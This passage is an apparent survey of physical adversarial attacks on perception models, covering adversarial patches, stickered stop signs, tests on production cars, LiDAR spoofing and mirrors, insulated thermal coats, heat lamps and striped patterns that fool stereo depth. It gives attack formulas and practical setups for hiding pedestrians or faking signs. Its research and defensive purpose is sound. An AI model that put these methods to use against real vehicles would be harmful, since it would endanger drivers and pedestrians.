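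The measured palette raised the attack success rate from 65.5% to 77.5% against the segmentation model DeepLabv3, but lowered it from 55.3% to 43.4% against CLIPSeg, which finds whatever is named in a text prompt. The choice of hues also mattered. Three palettes with the same number of colours and similar lightness and saturation gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6% against a third model. The researchers compared the measured palette with the alternative only in simulation, though it should help most when the patch is printed, because the printer can reproduce all its colours.

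### From faint noise to visible patches

Penalties cannot rescue a perturbation that is too faint for the camera to record. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be faint. Their attack replaces part of the picture with a patch p and places no limit on its colours:

maximise over p the average, over x, t and l, of log Pr(y_target | A(p, x, t, l))

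The operator A applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale, to the patch, then pastes it into image x at location l. The average covers many images and transformations, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance. Anyone could print the finished patch and use it elsewhere.

In the best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 classified a scene with a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers placed the patch, printed as a sticker, on the table, VGG16 classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. They suggest that a classifier that must give one label to an image of several objects learns to pick the most salient one, and that the patch is more salient to the network than any real object. Pasting a picture of a real toaster into the scene worked much less well, so the effect did not come simply from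 adding an image of a toaster.

Brown and colleagues computed that sticker with access to VGG16 and four other models. They also tried a patch on a phone app it was not designed for, and it worked only when it filled a large part of the picture. They mention the lack of a printability penalty as a possible reason. They also disguised the patch by shifting its colours towards a tie-dye pattern and cutting it into a peace sign. It kept much of its effect on the classifiers, and a bystander who noticed it might take it for art.

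### Curved surfaces, light and shadow

A flat patch distorts when someone wraps it around a car body or wears it on a shirt. To allow for this, attackers can model the surface as a mesh of small triangles and optimise the colour of each one through a differentiable renderer. They can still use the smoothness and printability penalties. In *Transferable Physical Attack against Object Detection with Separable Attention* (2022), the smoothness penalty compares the colours of adjacent triangles and weights each difference by the length of the edge they share. The printability penalty compares each triangle's colour with a list of printable colours.

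Other attacks use light or shadow and don't touch the object. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers have fooled models with laser beams, shadows, reflected light and neon beams. The attacker searches for a suitable position, shape or colour for the light instead of choosing every pixel. Such an attack can start and stop instantly and leave no mark, but it often needs dim surroundings or controlled lighting.

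Irshad and colleagues propose damage as a more durable disguise. They train a generative network on clean and damaged traffic signs to encode cracks, rust, dirt and fading as a short list of numbers. The attack adjusts those numbers, so the altered sign still looks plausibly weathered. They rate their method above four others on criteria such as persistence and variety, but they chose the criteria and made the judgements themselves. An attacker would still have to reproduce the chosen damage on the sign. Irshad and colleagues describe the damage as emerging passively over time, but real weathering won't follow an optimised pattern.

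### Optimising through the real printer and camera

All these methods depend on a simulation. An attacker can use a real printer and camera instead, but then has no formula to differentiate. A photograph shows what the printer and camera did to a pattern, but not how the result would change if one pixel of the file were brighter.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* solves this with a straight-through estimator. The loss at each step comes from a photograph of a fresh printout, as described above. To work backwards, the researchers pretend that printing and photographing changed nothing, and apply the gradient from the photograph directly to the file. If d stands for everything the printer and camera do, the model receives

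d(x + δ) = (x + δ) + C

where C is the measured difference between the photograph and the file. The calculation treats C as a constant, although it really depends on δ.

The shortcut works because brightening a pixel in the file usually brightens the same spot in the photograph. The size of the gradient may be wrong, but PGD uses only its sign. The assumption fails when the photograph and the file are misaligned, and blur makes it less accurate.

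This method left none of the six prints recognisable at 4/255, 8/255 or 16/255. PGD without it left three recognisable at 8/255 and two at 16/255. The method helped less at 2/255, where it left two recognisable instead of three. Each run of PGD needed 13 printouts, and the whole experiment needed 113. The researchers didn't test whether the finished prints worked under other lights or from other angles. They suggest combining the method with EOT, but an attacker averaging over ten viewing conditions would need ten photographs at every step.

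The researchers also adapted the method to patches in CARLA, a driving simulator whose realistic renderer is not differentiable. They used CARLA's images but computed the gradient with a much simpler renderer. A patch whose colours could change by at most 8/255 cut a detector's average precision, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms, from 43.3% to 4.2%. An attack that used only the simple renderer lowered it to just 38.7%, even with no limit on the patch's colours. The researchers did not print these patches.

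Biton and colleagues used a projector instead of a printer, which makes each trial much faster. Their system projects a patch onto the object, photographs the scene, updates the patch and repeats. The table gives YOLOv3's confidence in four objects in the laboratory, where the car was a model 33 centimetres long:

| Object | Sticker optimised on a computer | Projection optimised on the object |
|---|---|---|
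| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Car | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The differences are large, but better optimisation may not explain all of them. A projector adds light, and across the study's experiments the projections changed the picture about four times as much as the stickers did, measured by l2 distance. A fairer test would also project a patch optimised on a computer, which the study did not do.

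The projected patches' effectiveness also depended on the viewpoint and the surface. When the researchers used the higher of the scores from their camera's two lenses, confidence in the car was 0.59 instead of 0.16. In a test with another detector, projections hid white, light grey and yellow cups completely, but lowered confidence in a blue cup by only 45%. Outdoors, projections reduced a third detector's confidence in a parked car from 0.95 to zero, and in a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39. The method requires a clear line of sight and a stationary object, and observers may notice the projected light.

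### What robustness costs

The study of aerial decals measured how much an attack loses when one patch must work everywhere. On 24 simulated frames, the researchers compared patches made for a single frame with patches made for all vehicles, altitudes and positions. They made both kinds with and without limits on colour and design:

| Patch | Frames in which the model lost the vehicle | Vehicle pixels lost outside the patch |
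|---|---|---|
| One frame, any colours | 100% | 47.0% |
| One frame, printable design | 100% | 26.2% |
| All frames, any colours | 58.3% | 6.5% |
| All frames, printable design | 41.7% | 3.0% |

The single-frame patches show an upper limit on effectiveness, because the researchers tested each one on the frame it was made for. Even so, requiring one patch to work on every frame weakened the attack more than requiring it to be printable. It also changed how the patch worked. The single-frame patches disrupted the model's recognition of the whole vehicle, while the general ones mostly hid the parts they covered.

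Making a patch look ordinary can weaken the attack even further. In a separate test with a smaller patch, the researchers limited fine detail, speckle and colour, and required the patch to resemble a reference design. These limits left the optimiser 378 values to adjust instead of 196,608, and the success rate fell from 4.2% to 0.1%.

Averaging over altitudes did not remove the effect of distance either. Against the segmentation model used to make it, one patch succeeded in 69.1% of simulated frames taken from 19 to 30 metres up, but in 3.6% of those taken from above 50 metres. Lu and colleagues' point about distance therefore still applies to attacks designed to withstand changes in distance.

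### Do simulated gains hold on real objects?

In the same 2026 study, the researchers printed a decal, fixed it to two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without it. They scaled the camera distance to match the simulated altitudes. In 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range, the detector found the vehicle every time, with or without the decal. The attack's success rate in simulation was 12.1%.

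The attack may have failed to transfer, but the sample is too small to show that it did. If the true rate were 12.1%, 21 independent attempts would all fail about 7% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because the attempts came from only seven camera positions and so were not independent. The researchers conclude only that the true rate is probably below 13.3%. They saw one success, in a photograph taken from closer than the simulated range.

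The simulations also show why a patch needs to be compared with an ordinary design as well as with an unaltered object. One detector, FCOS, lost the vehicle in 5.3% of cases with the optimised patch and in 4.9% with an ordinary design of the same size, so almost all of the optimised patch's apparent success came from having something on the roof.

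## Do altered road signs fool the cars people drive?

Altered road signs reliably fool research models. In the broadest test so far on production cars, attacks meant to hide a sign failed in 28 of 30 set-ups. Attacks that make a car detect a sign that isn't there have succeeded much more often, and one likely reason is that some cars store every sign they detect.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known attack on a road sign uses a few black and white stickers. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, wanted a classifier to read a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

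λ · ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + the average over i of J( f(x_i + T_i(M·δ)), y* )

The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. The first term keeps the change small, NPS is the printability penalty, and J is the loss for the target label y*. The average is a form of expectation over transformation, but many of the images x_i are real photographs of signs at different distances, angles and light levels. T_i moves and turns the stickers to match the sign in each photograph.

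To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first optimised a perturbation over the whole sign with an l1 penalty, which concentrates the change in a few areas. They then placed the mask over those areas, shaped it like graffiti or abstract art, and optimised again.

They tested the results on two classifiers that they had trained themselves, LISA-CNN for American signs and GTSRB-CNN for German signs with American stop signs added. They photographed each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They also drove towards some of the signs at up to 20 mph with a phone on the car, and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave the target label:

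| Attack | Classifier | Fixed positions | Drive-by video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-style stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract-art stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract-art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of these attacks succeeded by only a small margin. LISA-CNN gave the abstract-art sign, viewed from 5 feet away at 45 degrees, a 37% probability of being a speed limit sign and a 31% probability of being a stop sign.

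The researchers also cropped every image to the sign by hand. When they used looser, partly random crops, the abstract-art stickers produced the target label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN still misclassified the sign 90% of the time, and GTSRB-CNN misclassified it every time.

### Why detectors are harder to fool

A car's camera records a whole street, so the software has to find the sign before it can read it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos of the stickered signs. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

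Lu and colleagues argue that cropping the signs had made the attack much easier. A sign cropped to its edges and resized to 32 × 32 pixels looks much the same from any distance. A detector draws its own box around the sign, usually a little off-centre, so the pattern's position within the box keeps shifting. The detector can also use the sign's surroundings to help identify it.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) then adapted RP2 to YOLO v2, a detector that divides a picture into a grid of 19 × 19 cells and proposes five boxes per cell. Each of the 1,805 boxes has its own probabilities for 80 kinds of object. An attack on a classifier has to change only one list of probabilities, but hiding a stop sign from YOLO v2 means lowering the stop-sign probability in every box. The new loss is therefore the highest stop-sign probability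 in any box. Early versions failed as soon as the sign moved within the frame, so the researchers placed and rotated it at random during optimisation.

The videos start 30 feet from the signs and end when the signs leave the picture. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector found no stop sign. The Faster R-CNN results measure transfer, because the attack was optimised only for YOLO v2.

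| Attack | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

This is a hiding attack, which makes a real object go undetected. Eykholt and colleagues also tried an appearing attack, which makes a system detect an object that is not there. They put patterned stickers on a wall and a cupboard, and YOLO v2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) developed both kinds of attack further and also measured success by the share of video frames in which the attack worked.

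### From missed frames to missed stops

A car doesn't have to detect a sign in every frame to stop for it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* tested this with printed stop signs carrying earlier attacks. The researchers stood the signs at the roadside and filmed them along the lane from 45 metres away to 4. They measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance, then made a simulated car miss it at the same rates. The car had a tracker, a planner and brakes, and drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed. In four of the five pairings of attack and detector, the attack hid the sign in 41% to 71% of frames on average, but the car never crossed the stop line.

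The frame counts partly explain this. RP2 had the highest average against YOLO v2, at 71.2%. But that average includes distances beyond 20 metres, where YOLO v2 never detected even an unaltered sign. A sign with no stickers would have scored 66.4% by the same count. The stickers lowered detection only within 10 metres, which is less than the distance of about 15 metres that a car travelling at 30 mph needs to stop.

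The tracker also protects the car. With the settings in Apollo, Baidu's driving software, the tracker registers an object after four consecutive detections and drops it only after six consecutive misses. An attack therefore has to hide the sign for most of the distance between where the detector could first pick it up and where the car must brake.

The researchers redesigned the attacks for that stretch. They left out distances at which a missed detection would make no difference, and they changed how often the optimiser practised on each apparent size of sign. A sign's size in the picture, s, is inversely proportional to its distance. At a steady speed, the number of frames in which it appears at size s is therefore proportional to 1/s², so small, distant signs fill most of the approach. Earlier attacks had given every size equal weight. The table covers speeds at which the car always stopped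 for an unaltered sign:

| Attack and detector | Speed | Violations, original attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Jia and colleagues published FTE, a sign attack, in 2022. Redesigning FTE raised its average success per frame against YOLO v3 from 53.3% to 70.4%. This modest gain was enough to make the car run the sign because it came at the right distances.

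These attackers had full access to the detector, and the simulation treated each missed frame as an independent event. The original attacks were also sometimes harmful. Under other tracking and braking settings, the original FTE attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in about 18% of runs at 35 mph. An earlier attack that hides pedestrians with a printed T-shirt caused collisions in about 47% of runs, and its redesigned version caused them in about 82%.

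### Four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested hiding attacks on four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they computed each attack on a surrogate model and relied on it transferring to the cars. They chose the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2, FTE and the one from *Seeing isn't Believing*. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three.

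The researchers made each attack with two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and for two signs, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit. Not every car displays both signs, which left 30 combinations. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign.

| Car | Signs it recognises | Combinations tested | Combinations that worked |
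|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 6 | 0 |
| C2 | Stop and speed limit | 12 | 2 |
| C3 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| C4 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 |

RP2 made with Faster R-CNN and the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* made with YOLO v5 both hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The other 28 combinations never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers. FTE failed on all four cars, although its original paper reported success against an unnamed production car.

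The two averages measure different things. The original papers mostly counted frames on research models, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole passes by a car. The original rates also varied widely, from 18.9% for RP2 (the outdoor sticker result on Faster R-CNN above) to 89.8% for FTE.

With three runs per combination, zero successes is weak evidence about any one attack. An attack that worked half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. The pattern across all 28 is much stronger evidence that these attacks rarely transfer to production cars.

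The researchers also tested only on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, at the site's speed limit of 5 mph. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign, but at 30 mph it takes less than 4. The cars therefore had about six times as long to detect the sign as they would on an ordinary road, which probably made the attacks look weaker than they are.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, although the researchers tested only one model from each of four of them. They named five candidate models to avoid revealing which four they tested.

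### How a car remembers a sign

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past its position. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, then drove the car past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory every time, and C1 never did. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds.

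Memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. To hide a sign, the attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, because one detection is enough for the car to store it. An appearing attack has to succeed only once. If the moments are independent and the attack succeeds at moment i with probability p_i, then

hiding succeeds with probability p_1 × p_2 × … × p_m

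appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_m)

Compare a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at any one moment with an appearing attack that works only 10% of the time:

| Moments at which the car could store a sign | Strong hiding attack (90%) | Weak appearing attack (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |

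With ten moments, the weak appearing attack succeeds almost twice as often as the strong hiding attack.

The study applied a version of these formulas to attacks measured outdoors on research models. RP2 hid the sign in 56.8% of frames, but its estimated success against a car with memory was 6.6%. The hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* worked in 87.1% of frames, and its estimated success against such a car was 45.1%. The same paper's appearing attack worked in a smaller share of frames, but its estimated success was higher, at 87.6%.

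Memory also changes which improvements to an attack are worth making. *Seeing isn't Believing* proposed nesting one pattern inside another, with the inner one for short distances and the outer one for long distances. When Wang and colleagues added this to an RP2 appearing attack, the attack worked in more frames at every distance. But its estimated success against a car with memory rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler pattern already succeeded at least once on almost every approach.

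The exact percentages depend on two uncertain assumptions. The first is how long a car must see a sign to store it. The experiments showed that one second is enough, but did not establish the minimum. Over the last 30 metres at 30 mph, a car that needs a full second has about two chances to detect the sign, while one that needs a twentieth of a second has about 45. The second assumption is that successive views are independent, which they are not, since they share the same print, light and camera. If an attack either worked or failed for a whole approach, the strong hiding attack in the table would succeed 90% of the time, however many chances the car had.

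Poor transfer from the surrogates probably accounts for much of the low success rate on production cars. Memory cannot explain all the failures, because all six attacks failed on C1, which has no such memory. C2, the only car that any attack fooled, does have it.

### Making a sign appear

The best result so far on production cars comes from an appearing attack called DiffSign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attack generates posters with Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from text. DiffSign adjusts the picture until the object detector YOLO v5 detects a chosen sign in it. A second model, CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text, is used to keep the picture close to a harmless description, such as a ghost painted on a board. The aim is for people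 to mistake the picture for an advertisement or graffiti.

The posters succeeded 97% of the time across cars from two leading brands and two types of sign. In outdoor video analysed with research models, they succeeded in an average of 83.3% of frames. The fake stop sign did worst at night, at 47.8%, but one brief detection is enough to fool a car that keeps detected signs in memory. In a driving simulation, DiffSign caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every run, while the earlier attacks used for comparison never did.

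Memory is only one possible reason for the gap between 97% and 6.67%, because the two studies also differed in attack method and goal. DiffSign also transfers unusually well between detectors. In digital tests on eight detectors, its fake stop sign succeeded 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for the appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*. The older attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector it was made for but no more than 20.4% on any other.

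An attacker could also put up an ordinary counterfeit stop sign, which would fool drivers as well as cars. An adversarial poster has an advantage over a counterfeit only if people don't recognise it as a sign, and that is difficult. When Ma and colleagues showed people images from an earlier text-to-image attack, 68% identified them as real traffic signs.

### Newer sign attacks

Some recent work has returned to testing classifiers on cropped pictures. *The Outline of Deception* confines its patch to a thin ring around the sign's edge, so the number or arrow in the middle stays clear. The ring covers less than 10% of the image on average, and extra penalties keep its colour and texture close to the sign's. The researchers printed the altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and cropped the photographs. The attack fooled the classifier it was made for 78.3%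 of the time and three others 43.3% to 51.7% of the time. Every classifier read the unaltered prints correctly, so the errors came from the patch. But the success rate fell with distance even within this short range, and the test included no detector.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used RP2 to test a defence. The researchers stuck two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign, covering about 19% of its surface, and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Four classifiers without the defence identified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions trained with the defence did so in 12. The researchers had not optimised the bars against the defended models, so an attack that did this might fool them more often.

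Colour remains a problem for physical attacks too. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) placed a rotating infrared display in front of real signs and found that reflections and white balance made a stop sign's red differ from the simulated red.

### Cars without a separate sign detector

Some newer driving systems are end-to-end, meaning that a single network turns camera images into steering commands or a planned path. These systems have no separate detector to fool, so researchers measure the effect on the driving itself. *UniAda* (2026) computes one faint digital perturbation that works on many images and disturbs steering and acceleration together. On three end-to-end systems, it increased the steering error by 2.9 to 8.6 degrees more than the next-best method did. A steering error can lead to a crash more directly than a wrong label can, but a car can often correct it a moment later.

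Closed-loop tests allow for such corrections, because each action of the car changes what its camera records next. *AD²* (2026) ran such tests in the CARLA simulator and notes that they are still rare in research on attacks against self-driving cars. It simulated interference with the camera signal, rather than altered signs, and found that disturbing only some frames made the driving significantly worse.

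*Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches on four end-to-end planners, using recorded drives. On one representative drive, a patch optimised to cause collisions had a 100% attack success rate against all four. But a patch of random texture also had a 100% success rate against one of them, without changing its collision rate. Across the full set of drives, random patches had success rates of 45% and 55% in two comparisons, and in one of these the planner's driving score did not fall. For these planners, a high attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of danger on the road.

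## How do attacks change when the sensor is a laser, a heat camera or a stereo pair?

When a sticker on a road sign causes an error, the camera has recorded the sticker accurately and the model has misread the image. Many cars and robots also have sensors that measure distance or heat, and an attack on those sensors can take effect before any model runs.

An attacker can interfere with a sensor's physics so that the capture pipeline P records something false, or shape an object so that the model f makes an error on a correct measurement. These attacks need different defences, because retraining the model can't recover a measurement that the sensor never made, and a better sensor would only measure the shaped object more accurately.

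### False echoes and shaped objects

LiDAR measures distance with laser light. The sensor fires a short pulse, times the echo, and multiplies half that time by the speed of light. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means a surface 30 metres away. The distance and the direction of the beam give one point in space, and a sweep of the surroundings produces many thousands of points, called a point cloud. A model then groups the points into cars, people and other obstacles.

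A basic LiDAR cannot distinguish the echo of its own pulse from a similar pulse that someone else sends. If a false pulse arrives 67 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, the sensor records a surface 10 metres away, even if the road is empty. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used this weakness in the first security study of LiDAR-based perception in self-driving cars, to try to make an obstacle appear just in front of the victim. The attacker must time the pulses precisely, because an error of one nanosecond moves a point by 15 centimetres. Some newer sensors make the attack harder by varying the intervals between their pulses or giving each pulse its own signature, so success against an older sensor is weak evidence that an attack would work on a newer one.

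Interference can also make a LiDAR sensor discard real points before they reach the model. *The Heat is On*, by Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, describes earlier work that did this by exploiting the sensor's automatic filtering.

Attackers can fool a LiDAR detector with a shaped object, without using a laser of their own. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* describes a 2020 attack in which Tu and colleagues optimised the shape of a 3D mesh and placed it on the roof of a simulated car. Every point in the resulting point cloud correctly records a surface. The attacker adjusts the corners of the mesh instead of the colours of pixels, because the detector works mainly from geometry and a printed pattern would be little use. Other researchers have 3D-printed optimised shapes as obstacles.

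### Mirrors and light-bending film

An attacker can fool a LiDAR with a mirror, without transmitting any signal. The sensor times the echo correctly but calculates the object's position as if the light had travelled in a straight line. If a pulse travels 8 metres to a mirror and another 12 metres sideways to a parked car, the sensor plots the car 20 metres straight ahead, behind the mirror. A mirror can also deflect the beam away from a real obstacle, so no echo returns. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with earlier attacks, which mostly injected laser pulses or tampered with the electronics.

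A later version of the study, summarised in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), traced the effect through a complete vehicle running Autoware driving software. A mirror of 0.18 square metres, costing less than $60, produced false objects that the software labelled "vehicle" 74% of the time. The errors passed through planning and control and led to emergency braking. The researchers consider a robust defence an open problem because the light the sensor receives is genuine.

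The same conference gave its best-paper award to a paper by Calipari, Kühr and colleagues, who covered sensors with a film that bends light by a fixed angle. A 20-degree shift makes an object 30 metres ahead appear about 10 metres to one side, roughly three lane widths. It seriously disrupted lane detection from camera images and the LiDAR's estimate of the vehicle's own movement, and these errors could send a car into the opposite lane. The detectors' confidence scores barely fell, so a monitor that checks only for falling confidence would miss the attack.

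The researchers tested the film in the laboratory and on a research vehicle. They propose detecting it by looking for optical traces of the film or by checking whether the scene makes sense. The attacker's main obstacle is getting access to the sensor. Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that someone has to stick the film over it, although both kinds of sensor can be reached from outside the car.

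### Drawing with heat

A thermal camera records the long-wave infrared radiation that objects give off, not the visible light they reflect. Two inks on the same shirt have almost the same temperature, so a printed pattern is nearly invisible to the camera. Researchers have made patterns that it can record using small bulbs, carbon heaters, warming and cooling pastes, insulation, and films that give off little infrared.

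In the 2026 study of person detectors, the pattern is 36 squares of aerogel, a very light insulating material, fixed inside an ordinary coat. Each square is 6 centimetres wide and blocks body heat, so it shows up black in the thermal image. The attacker can't change the squares' colour, so the optimiser adjusts only each square's position and rotation, 108 numbers in total. It uses expectation over transformation to lower the detector's confidence in the person across simulated changes in angle, temperature and cloth. A small penalty keeps the squares from overlapping.

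Eight volunteers then wore the coat, turning on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from a thermal camera. The table gives the share of people whom the detector YOLOv9 missed:

| Clothing | Simulation | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat | 4.7% | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| 36 squares placed at random | 38.2% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| 36 squares placed by the optimiser | 86.4% | 80.1% | 76.9% |

The arrangement of the insulation matters more than the amount. In simulation, 60 squares did slightly worse than 36, and the same group had earlier found that fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect. The coat therefore works by changing the heat pattern rather than hiding body heat. The camera measures the heat correctly, but the model fails to recognise the pattern as a person.

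The attack also loses less effectiveness between simulation and reality than most printed patches do, perhaps because large black squares don't depend on fine detail or exact colours. With the wearer facing the camera, the success rate stayed above 78% from 3 to 8 metres but fell quickly beyond that. Crossing the arms, which covers part of the pattern, reduced the rate from 81.1% to 60.8%. In weather above about 30°C, the squares approach body temperature and the pattern fades.

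A coat optimised against YOLOv9 alone transferred poorly to other detectors. In physical tests, it hid people from YOLOv8 50.1% of the time and from DINO, which has a different architecture, only 18.6% of the time. A second coat, optimised against three detectors, raised these figures to 68.3% and 57.3%.

None of the nine defences tried in simulation helped much. The best was adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. It lowered the attack's success rate from 86.4% to 75.1%. Adding more attacked images might have helped, but in a similar defence using random squares, raising the share of altered images above a tenth made the detector much worse on ordinary images.

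### Heat sources that upset the camera

Bhupathiraju and colleagues attacked the thermal camera's image processing. They used a $20 ceramic reptile heat lamp, which reaches 240°C and gives off no visible light.

The main weakness lies in how the camera adjusts contrast. It records many thousands of heat levels but has to compress them into 256 levels of brightness. When it does this linearly, a pixel with raw value I becomes

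brightness = α · 255 · (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

where I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest values in the image and α is a constant for the camera. One very hot object raises I_max and leaves less of the range for everything else. As a simplified example, suppose the raw value is proportional to temperature and α is 1. In a scene that runs from 10°C to 40°C, a pedestrian at 34°C is 119 levels brighter than a road at 20°C. Add a lamp at 240°C, and the difference falls to about 16 levels.

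Thermal cameras normally avoid this with non-linear methods, which give more of the range to the temperatures that fill most of the picture. But the most common of these methods becomes linear when no temperature appears often enough to exceed a set limit. This happened in 19% of images in a standard driving dataset at one realistic limit, and in 32% at a higher one.

A second weakness comes from calibration. Every few minutes, the camera estimates the false signal at each pixel and subtracts it from later images. If a hot object stays in view before a calibration, the camera treats part of its heat as sensor error. After the object has gone, a dark shape remains in its place until the next calibration. A lamp masked to the outline of a person can therefore leave a false pedestrian behind. The correction builds up gradually. On one camera, each step closed about a fifth of the remaining gap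 to full strength, so the shape reached 67% after five steps and 99.9% after 31.

The researchers tested both weaknesses from a car travelling at 40 km/h, using three thermal cameras and three detectors. The ranges and minimums cover all three detectors:

| Camera | Real pedestrian missed beside a lamp | False pedestrian detected after exposure to a lamp |
|---|---|---|
| InfiRay T2S | 93–100% | At least 91.8% |
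| FLIR Boson | 100% | At least 55.1% |
| XK-C130 | 43–78% | At least 83.6% |

The attack in the first column is a practical threat because it needs only a lamp at the roadside. It worked equally well by day and by night in a separate test with a crossing pedestrian. Without the lamp, the detectors had found the pedestrian at least 96% of the time. However, the researchers set the Boson's limit in that test so that its contrast adjustment would be linear, so the results don't show how often that condition holds.

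False pedestrians are harder to produce. The lamp had to be half a metre from two of the cameras and 3 metres from the Boson, although a larger heat source could work from further away. All these figures are also model-level, since they come from running detectors on recorded images and not from testing whether a car would brake.

A third weakness, reflection inside the lens, is less practical. A hot object can produce a faint copy of itself on the opposite side of the image, and in thermal lenses the copy keeps the object's shape. With the lamp 1 to 2 metres away, the copy was mistaken for a pedestrian in 61% to 100% of night-time images from a stationary camera. When a small vehicle approached at 2.5 km/h, the rate fell to between 24% and 76%.

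Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a defence for each weakness. To protect contrast, the camera ignores sudden spikes of extreme heat when it sets its temperature range. With this defence, one detector found a pedestrian beside a lamp at least 96.3% of the time at distances of 5 to 20 metres. To protect calibration, the camera stops updating any pixel whose correction has risen for too many frames in a row. To remove reflections, it darkens the part of the image opposite any very hot region, which could also dim a real person there. The researchers did not test the defences against attackers who knew about them and adapted.

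### Stripes and stereo depth

A stereo camera estimates depth by comparing two pictures taken from slightly different positions. It finds the same point in both and measures how far the point has shifted, which is called the disparity. Nearby points shift more than distant ones:

depth = f · B / disparity

Here f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the lenses. With f = 1,000 pixels and B = 12 centimetres, the back of a car 10 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels.

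The software has to match each point with the right partner. On a plain number plate or a dented bumper, only one match fits well. On stripes that repeat every 6 pixels, a stripe matches its neighbours as well as it matches itself:

| Match | Disparity | Estimated depth |
|---|---|---|
| One stripe off | 6 pixels | 20 m |
| Correct stripe | 12 pixels | 10 m |
| One stripe off, the other way | 18 pixels | 6.7 m |

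Both pictures are accurate, but they don't contain enough information to settle which match is right.

Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi found that visual patterns can mislead multiple sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). In a driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system placed part of the vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Even a small pattern can have this effect if it is well placed. The announcement gives no success rates or distances, so it does not show how reliable the attack is.

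Fences and other regular structures can cause the same error by accident, so this is a safety problem even without an attacker. The team's defence for conventional algorithms recognises repeated patterns and keeps the software from choosing a wrong match. For AI systems, the team changed the models instead of adding more examples of stripes to the training data. The team tested the defences in simulation and on a real vehicle.

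### Pulsed light and merged exposures

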